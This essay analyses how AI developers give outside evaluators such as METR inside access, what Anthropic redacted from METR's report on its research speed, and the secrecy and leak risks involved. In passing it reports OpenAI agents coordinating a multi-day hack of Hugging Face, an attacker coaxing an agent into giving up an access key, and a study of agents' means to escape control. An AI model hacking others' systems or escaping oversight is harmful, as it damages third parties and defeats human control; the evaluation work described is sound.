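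The US Census Bureau runs secure rooms for researchers who need its confidential records. The researchers swear a lifelong oath and face prison or a heavy fine for breaking it, and staff check their results before release. On-site-only analysis at an AI developer differs mainly in that the evaluator, unlike a Census researcher, isn't limited to a fixed set of files. An evaluator who finds a puzzling number can check the code behind it and then ask the engineer who ran the job.

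With remote queries, the analyst never sees the raw records. Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying patient records, write their programs using dummy data, and the system runs the programs on the real records. A secure enclave keeps the data in a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The data owner and the analyst agree on a program in advance, and the chip produces a signed record of which program ran.

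These methods would suit a settled question, such as what share of a company's chips ran safety experiments last month. They are much less useful for discovering that the question was wrong. An analyst who sees only a count of experiments can't tell what the company counted as an experiment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make claims about the risk of losing control of AI that are precise enough to verify, so investigators need to form hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Questions about research speed need the same open-ended approach.

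### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like information about compute or training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and conclusions.

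Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the team's access to internal tools is roughly on a par with that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

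Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, attorney–client privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

These terms are easy to confuse with those of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and overlapped with the new access for two weeks. Anthropic had much wider powers over the report on that assessment, and used them heavily.

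| | Assessment of research speed, August–October 2026 | Access announced on October 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic may remove | Any non-public information | Information in narrow, predefined categories |
| What METR may say about it | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | What kind of thing Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks the removal justified |

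The disclosure rights in the middle column come from the transparency approach METR set out on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. They are modest, but they stop a company from removing the main evidence for a conclusion and letting readers think the conclusion rests on what remains.

The new terms don't make clear whether training methods and compute allocation are protected. The examples of protected information include model architectures but neither of these, although Anthropic said it can't share compute and training information publicly. If the full list of categories omits them, METR could publish a table of computing power by research direction, and rivals would learn a lot from it. If the list includes them, much of the evidence about research speed could be left out of the next report, as it was from the last one, even if the categories are narrow.

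Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the physical access but not the authority, because a bank examiner works for a government and has legal powers that the bank can't withdraw. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The October terms address part of this criticism. Anthropic has now given up its veto over publication, but it can still end the access.

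### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. OpenAI announced the programme on November 16 with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each evaluation needs, they get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code and training data.

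*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, are working inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

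Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this looks more like contract work than outside evaluation. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

OpenAI says that the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. None of these projects is about how fast OpenAI's research is moving. The programme therefore puts outsiders in the same building as the productivity records without asking them to study those records, and the public still depends on OpenAI's own posts for figures such as its agents' success rates.

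Apollo Research's terms are still a useful model. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

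This rule on conversations would matter a lot for research productivity data, because many of the numbers are ambiguous until someone who was there explains them, as OpenAI did for the rise in its older models' computing power. Under Apollo Research's terms, an evaluator could use such an explanation to understand the data but might not be allowed to pass it on. Readers would then see the evaluator's conclusion without the fact that led to it.

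### What evaluators carry out in their heads

Controls on laptops and files do not stop people from remembering what they see. In the earlier compute-table example, anyone could memorise in a few seconds that one training method's share of computing power had risen from 2% to 15%. A reviewer can remove that fact from a report but can't stop a former evaluator from using it in a new job, perhaps unintentionally.

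Giving evaluators employee-like access works against the compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. Suppose a developer has twelve research directions with 30 researchers each, each researcher knows only their own direction's secret, and six evaluators can see all twelve secrets. If everybody is equally likely to leak everything they know, the researchers account for 360 possible leaks (one each) and the evaluators for 72 (twelve each), so the evaluators make up under 2% of the people but account for a sixth of the risk.

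Letting each evaluator see only two directions would cut their share of the risk to about 3%. But the team would then struggle to judge whether the company as a whole had sped up, because no one on it could compare all the directions.

The calculation probably overstates the danger. Senior managers and the company's own risk team also see many directions at once, so the evaluators would account for less than a sixth of the total. And an engineer who built a method can rebuild it after moving to a rival, while an evaluator who saw it in a table has only a hint.

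An evaluator who hopes to work for the company under review may go easy on it, and an evaluator who joins its competitor may take secrets there. US law addresses the first problem in banking by barring senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from working for a bank they recently examined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The second problem is harder to solve in California, where most agreements not to join a competitor are unenforceable. A developer there would have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, and it might never learn that a former evaluator had given a rival a useful hint.

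A developer can also buy a whole organisation. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If a developer bought an evaluator that had worked inside a competitor, the developer would then employ the people who remembered the competitor's records.

Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit. The same ties matter for secrecy as well as independence, because an evaluator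 who has just read Anthropic's compute records could have lunch beside a researcher from another developer.

### The evaluator as a target

Several competing developers share confidential information with METR, so a thief could look there for secrets from all of them. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR, and shows the level as a prefix on documents and chat channels. It gives each unreleased model it can access an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output, and they work on a separate, secret copy of the analysis code.

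METR also trains its staff to keep secrets in conversation. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interrogation, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and betting on public prediction markets where a person may have inside information. Staff should also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a listener can then work out by elimination what it does have. An evaluator who has worked on site at one developer could make the same kind of mistake by asking an engineer at the next, "Have you tried this?"

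METR (2026) reported two security incidents in August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI-written app on the server had a flaw that silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key to a developer's public models, got it, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its evaluations use so much computing power that odd errors and heavy traffic look normal.

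The developer had given METR those credits for free. That is hard to avoid for a small organisation that has to run large tests on expensive models, but it shows how difficult it would be for an evaluator to be fully independent of the companies it evaluates.

In May, METR got a tip that hackers who seemed to want access to frontier models had targeted it. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. In the same period, METR had accidentally put online a way to query one of its databases. A bug in that system could have exposed unpublished data, including data from models METR classes as sensitive, which was there by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had interacted with the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they found the bug or read any private data.

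METR believes that neither attacker reached sensitive information, and calls both incidents near-misses. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March incident. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate infrastructure. Neither incident involved METR's most sensitive category of data, which covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The May incident is more worrying for developers because someone had misfiled data, and the separation between categories depends on correct filing.

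On-site-only analysis would have helped against both attacks, because records that never left the developer would not have been on METR's servers. But it also gives hackers a new reason to target evaluators. A stolen METR password might once have exposed some test results, but a stolen login for an evaluator with employee-like access could open the developer's own systems. METR accepts only logins that use FIDO2, a standard designed to resist stolen passwords and fake login pages. A developer would want at least the same protection on the accounts it gives to evaluators.

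### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, who have to know what they may share. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

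The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

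The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a researcher can tell an evaluator more than the company has agreed to share, and a company can't protect secrets if every employee decides alone what to reveal. But the effect on other employees may be similar either way, because those who are unsure what they can share will probably say less. An evaluator can't tell whether an engineer who avoids a question is hiding something or being careful. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues gives employees a simple rule, but it also makes it easier to reveal a secret accidentally in conversation.

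### What readers can check

An evaluator working on site can read the logs, question the people who made them and notice what the company's summary of its records left out, so it doesn't have to accept that summary. Readers, however, have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

How much readers have to trust an on-site analysis depends on its subject. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's account, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text points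 out. Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. Records of what misbehaving agents did contain few algorithmic secrets, unlike records of which experiments worked, which consist largely of such secrets.

Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also lets outsiders see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, outsiders may not be able to tell a thorough investigation from a lazy one.

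Cotra also argues that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about each other's work from public information. Cotra sees this as a benefit for safety methods, because a rival that reads how a company monitors its agents can copy the practice. But rivals could also learn from research productivity data such as experiment records, so a developer would conclude that it should keep that data private.

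A second evaluator could make up for some of the missing evidence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a developer let another team answer the same question from the same records, readers could see whether the two answers matched. This works best if the teams have little in common. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Two teams from the same social circle could easily share a blind spot, so their agreement would be weaker evidence about the records than agreement between, say, METR and a national audit office.

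## What redaction cost the METR report on Anthropic

METR published its assessment of research speed at Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Its staff had read many of the records that a rival would most like to see, on terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". After the redactions, readers can still check much of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving, but hardly any of its conclusions about the cause or about what comes next.

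### How METR did the work

Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the internal data it received, which included:

- metrics on pre-training and RL;
- the training compute in each domain;
- benchmark scores for internal models;
- analyses of how much AI speeds up the work;
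- forecasts of a future model's metrics.

METR also saw headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. One of the most useful items was the date a model became available to most employees, which lets an analyst put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its public models.

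METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied for those models, so even readers of an unredacted report would have had to trust the company's own testing.

An evaluator's independence matters more when readers can't inspect the evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use), and METR used most of them for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

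### What Anthropic withheld

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public text also gives no figures for how much each stage of training has sped up or AI's contribution to each stage. Readers have only a benchmark trend, some staff polls and remarks, and METR's judgements.

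| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Benchmark trend and alternative analyses | Partly |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the reason | METR's judgement, and outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's chips | Only roughly |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | Staff polls and remarks | No |
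| AI mostly assists researchers and rarely works alone on what matters most | Staff remarks, and Anthropic's own index of automation | Partly |
| No clear bottleneck will stop further acceleration within 12 months | METR's judgement | No |
| The models of July 15 may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold | One calculated figure and a quotation from a private report | Partly |

### The pace of improvement

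METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, then gives each model a single score. Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, reports that the trends METR fitted to the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, 1.9 times as fast.

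The 95% interval around that ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters so much because the scale has no natural unit, so nobody can directly measure whether the step from a score of 160 to 170 is as big as the step from 130 to 140. The 1.9 would become about 2.9 if each point on the upper part of the scale represented 1.5 points' worth of progress, and about 1.1 if each represented only 0.6.

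METR's estimate also depends on the choice of models, and falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's. If the recent slope is still 29 points a year, that implies an earlier pace of about 21 points instead of 15. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trailed the best developers in 2025, in which case its slow progress before the change exaggerates the speed-up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The models already solve most of the tasks, so further gains barely show.

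Readers can weigh all these points from the public text, and outsiders can test Anthropic's released models. But they can't rebuild AECI, which includes many of the company's internal benchmarks, or test the unreleased models that raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The redacted evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed METR's estimate of the pace much, so a careful reader of the public text knows almost as much about the pace as METR does. After seeing all the evidence, most of the team settled on about two, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. That range is nearly as wide as the 1.1 to 2.9 range calculated from the benchmarks alone, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because the first reflects people's judgement and the second comes from alternative calculations. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That may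 be true, but the private evidence probably helped mainly to rule out figures close to 1.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused a majority of the acceleration in October, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the change, AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached the same figure from METR's report. If the pace doubled but AI caused at most half of the change, as Tadepalli sceptically estimates, AI multiplied the pace by no more than about 1.4.

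Readers have little to help them choose between these figures. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. Cotra is a colleague of the investigators but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, and so also has to take the 80% figure on trust.

The public evidence is mixed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

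The figure of 12 is hard to use because its implications depend on the model. In Tadepalli's formula, 12 times the labour with research compute fixed would multiply software progress by 12^0.55, or nearly four, well above METR's estimate for the company as a whole. Cotra uses a different model and finds that the poll fits METR's result well. Training compute also contributes to overall progress, so doubling its rate requires software progress to go perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the requirement to around ten.

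Both calculations are reasonable, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is closer to the truth. An analyst would need to know how Anthropic's research compute has grown and how much harder its recent gains were to find, the sorts of figures METR saw but could not publish.

The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. As Cotra describes the version in force since July, the threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that overall progress be, or be about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI's automation of research, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

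The published trend concerns the first condition, and the redacted evidence mostly concerns the second. In its share sale filing, made public the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. "Plausibly" is a weak standard, so METR's verdict may be enough to meet it without published reasons, but an outsider who disputed the verdict would have nothing to examine.

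METR's view that AI mostly assists researchers is easier to check. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. According to Globaia, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each one it does. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of them, up from 1% in March, and fully automated none. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and came within one level on the six-level scale 97% of the time, while two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The index measures how widely AI is used across these tasks, but not whether the remaining human tasks limit the pace of the work.

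### Bottlenecks and forecasts

Readers lost the most information about future acceleration. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, and called the risk of it significant. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR had also seen forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

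Globaia reports that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that METR thinks it may have missed some. Since this happened even with internal data and access to staff, another analyst might well read the same evidence differently. A second opinion would therefore be most useful on METR's conclusion about the bottlenecks, but outsiders can't give one.

Norman, Landes and Waterman, whom Globaia cites, point out that the evidence in METR's report doesn't yet show which of two explanations of its result is right. If the speed-up was a one-time jump and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about as much progress as two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model forecasts four to five years' worth, with some chance of far more. The published trend fits both explanations, but evidence about bottlenecks could help tell them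 apart, because a self-reinforcing speed-up continues only while no other input runs short.

Forecasters had to update on METR's conclusion alone. Three months before METR published, even the AI Futures Project's most bullish forecaster had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. On November 10 all six said they expected AI to match the best human researchers at AI companies, and to do all of their coding, in 2027. They called their analysis highly preliminary. Their reasoning may be sound, but such a large change of view would normally follow evidence that others could examine.

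### The check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The only public figure for the split is therefore Anthropic's own report that 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week of July. Anthropic classified work that helps safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so the 6% is on the low side. If a tenth of the compute counted as capabilities went to such mixed work, reclassifying it as safety would raise the safety share to about 15%. An outside check could have shown how the company separated the two categories and whether the week was typical.

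When it published that figure in September, Anthropic said it planned to embed outside evaluators who would monitor key metrics, including this one. Nobody outside the company has yet confirmed how it divides its compute.

A dropped check is harder for readers to notice than a redaction because it produces no finding to mark as removed. Readers learned of this one because METR chose to mention it. Its result would also have been among the safest things in the report to publish, since a split between two such broad categories doesn't identify any method.

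### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's companion review shows a less obvious loss. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, says the rating has "noticeably less conviction" than before because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic told the public that AI had accelerated its work, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, from which METR calculated its 1.97, Anthropic conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

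The public sentence may well have been true. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR compares the current pace with an earlier period, and its October estimate leaves AI's own contribution at about 1.7, which is also below two.

But the public sentence made the company sound more certain than it was. Its private estimate implies that the chance of the true figure exceeding two was below one half, though far from negligible. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have put that chance near zero. The public had only the more confident wording for 83 days, until Anthropic published the report on August 14. During that time the company's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI was building more of its successors.

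Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but it did not redact the 1.97 figure or the quotation from METR's review. It is more likely that the figures were never algorithmic secrets than that they became less sensitive in the 83 days, because a ratio for the whole company does not identify any method, new or old. Anthropic could therefore probably have published them in August.

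### Earlier METR reviews

The August report left readers more dependent on METR's judgement than its earlier reviews of Anthropic's claims did. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes three of these earlier reviews. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would miss. For the second, a March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gave METR a version that included the redacted passages (METR, 2026).

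The third review, in May 2026, covered the risk that AI automates research, as the November work had. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the public still lacked much of the evidence, because Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. Evidence left out of a report never needs redacting, so counting redactions can make a thin report look more open than a detailed one with passages blacked out.

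In that review METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, a mistake that would be hard to spot from a summary. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted it because its own tests showed that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those areas. Outsiders could examine much of this extra evidence, whereas in November METR was persuaded mostly by evidence that Anthropic had removed.

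METR's Frontier Risk Report provides the sharpest contrast. It assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

METR qualified that statement. A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them, partly to protect its working relationships. It also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Under these conditions, four companies would be expected to have a cleaner record than one company under closer study. But Anthropic took part in both exercises, with the same evaluator, only months apart, so the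 subject matter is probably the main reason for the difference.

### Why evidence of acceleration is hard to publish

The Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to escape control. METR could answer much of that by testing the models itself and drawing on public research. A rival can usually produce the same kind of evidence by testing its own models. The companies also told METR about trends in their pace of progress, but the main conclusion did not depend on publishing those trends.

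The pace of improvement at one company is also fairly easy to write about, because it shows up in results. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do but reveal little about how the company built it, and most become public when the model goes on sale.

To show that AI produced the speed-up, an analyst has to rule out alternatives such as a new training method, better data, more chips or a run of good hires. That means saying what changed in each area and how much it contributed. METR's two slopes differ by 14 points a year, and 80% of that is about 11 points. As an invented example, suppose METR had supported its 80% figure with a breakdown in which seven of the extra points came from agents building better RL tasks, four from agents running pre-training experiments and three from methods that new staff brought with them. Readers could then check the 80% figure and dispute each entry. A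 rival would learn that agents building RL tasks had produced half of the extra progress, and would know where to put its own agents.

Removing the labels would not help, because a breakdown with 11 points for "AI" and three for "other" restates the claim without supporting it. For this question, the details that make the evidence convincing are largely the same ones that would help a competitor.

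The withheld categories differ in how much they would reveal. A list of bottlenecks comes close to describing the research programme, since a company that says it is short of good RL tasks also reveals that it has solved whatever limited it before. Intermediate measures from pre-training and RL would show which stage is improving. A single total for algorithmic progress reveals little, but an estimate that lists the gain from each method is itself a secret.

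Forecasts are sensitive for the shortest time. A rival could use a prediction of the next model's scores to judge how big a jump to expect and whether to hurry its own release. Once the model is out, anyone can measure most of those scores, and the old forecast is useful mainly for judging how well the company predicts its own progress. METR could have shown readers whether Anthropic's earlier forecasts had been too low, which nobody outside the company can now see.

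## The case for withholding the data, premise by premise

Anthropic has explained its redactions to the METR report only briefly. The fullest public explanation is in a letter of December 4, 2026 to a UK parliamentary committee from Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) described the removed information as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, had already given much the same two reasons on X.

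These reasons leave out some steps of the argument. To justify keeping the data from everyone outside the company except METR, Anthropic needs four premises:

1. The withheld data carry information about methods that rivals could use.
2. Rivals would get this information before they found it out for themselves.
3. The harm from faster rivals is greater than the harm from losing outside scrutiny.
4. No channel narrower than publication would serve.

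The first three premises are enough to justify keeping data out of a public report, but a company also needs the fourth to justify refusing a regulator or parliament that offers to keep the data confidential.

The premises also have to hold for each redacted item, not just for the report as a whole. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding for a given item, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 41% chance that all four held. The premises are probably correlated, since the most revealing data also tend to give rivals the longest head start, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

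### Do the data reveal methods?

Some of the redacted data, such as the details of bottlenecks, would almost certainly reveal algorithmic secrets, but a single total for algorithmic progress would reveal little. White nevertheless gave Parliament the same reason for all the redactions.

A competitor's choice to publish a figure is some evidence that the figure is harmless. OpenAI would lose as much as Anthropic from leaking a method, so it presumably thinks the figures it publishes are safe. No section heading in OpenAI's November report mentions bottlenecks, forecasts or the gains from particular methods. The two companies therefore seem to withhold roughly the same categories of data. This supports Anthropic's claim about those categories only slightly, because both companies benefit from secrecy.

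Until November, Anthropic also withheld at least one figure that this premise doesn't cover, the 1.97 speed-up that METR calculated from the private version of the August risk report. Outsiders can't tell how many of the remaining redactions also fall outside the premise.

METR is the only independent reader of the full text, so it could judge whether the redactions were necessary. But the terms of the assessment let it disclose little about them, and it has given no public opinion on the question. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

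### How much secret advantage is there?

A leak does more damage the longer the secret would otherwise have lasted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an insight's shelf life, which depends on how soon a better method replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, and others for years.

They also consider these insights among the most valuable assets in AI. A leak could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build, and could let a developer with few chips compete with one that has many. They point to DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of better algorithms. But DeepSeek worked out important methods for itself and then published an account of them.

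Buck doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce", partly because open-weight models trail the best closed ones closely. Buck can name only a few algorithmic secrets that mattered for safety, and all of them are now largely public. Some companies are also good at picking up rumours about each other, so a rival may already have heard part of what a leaked table would show.

The comments on Buck's post show how uncertain the evidence is. One commenter agreed that companies have few secrets, and attributed their lead mostly to computing power and a stronger incentive not to train on the test questions. If that is right, the scores of open-weight models are inflated and the real gap is wider than it looks. Another thought companies had kept many trade secrets, but could not explain why the gap was still small. Distillation may explain more than Buck allows, the open models may be worse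 than they seem, or the secrets may not matter much.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The threefold annual gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite comes from all algorithmic progress, including everything that researchers published. It shows what a year's worth of new methods is worth, but not how many months' worth one company has that its rivals lack. Buck's argument is about the number of months. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival that learned everything a company knew would multiply its effective computing power by

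3^(lead in years)

| Company's lead in methods | Rival's gain if methods improve threefold a year | Rival's gain if they improve twice as fast (ninefold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 months | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |

If a rival learned all the methods behind even a small lead of three months, it would be like getting about 30% more chips for free. For a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, that is worth a lot of money. Research productivity data would give the rival only a fraction of this, because the data contain hints about the methods, not the methods themselves.

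Secrets also become more valuable as research speeds up, which is why the figures in the right-hand column are higher. That column is only a rough guide, because it assumes that algorithmic progress has doubled its pace, while METR's factor of two is for models' overall improvement.

Another comment on Buck's post makes a point that favours secrecy. The commenter writes that some people at a company are already thinking about a research direction years before the company knows it will work. Researchers at rival companies have probably considered many of the same ideas, but they don't know which ones work. A record of experiments and computing power reveals this, so it could be valuable to a rival even if ideas spread quickly.

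The case for secrecy weakens over time, though, because rivals eventually catch up. METR finished collecting evidence on October 29, 2026. Rivals would know the newest methods behind that evidence by the end of January 2027 if Anthropic's lead is three months, or by the end of August if it is ten months, which is how long OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret. White wrote that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off, but gave no date for lifting any of the redactions.

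### Commercial harm and safety harm

"It could accelerate other AI developers" can be two separate arguments, one that Anthropic would lose business and another that the whole race would become more dangerous.

The commercial harm falls on Anthropic and its shareholders. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the company has just listed on Nasdaq after the largest initial public offering in history. But its customers might benefit if a rival caught up and the two had to compete harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the spread of broad improvements to hurt the company that made them, but call the effect on society "highly contested". A company has a legitimate interest in protecting work it paid for, but that interest alone seems too small to outweigh the public's interest in knowing whether AI development is about to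 run out of control.

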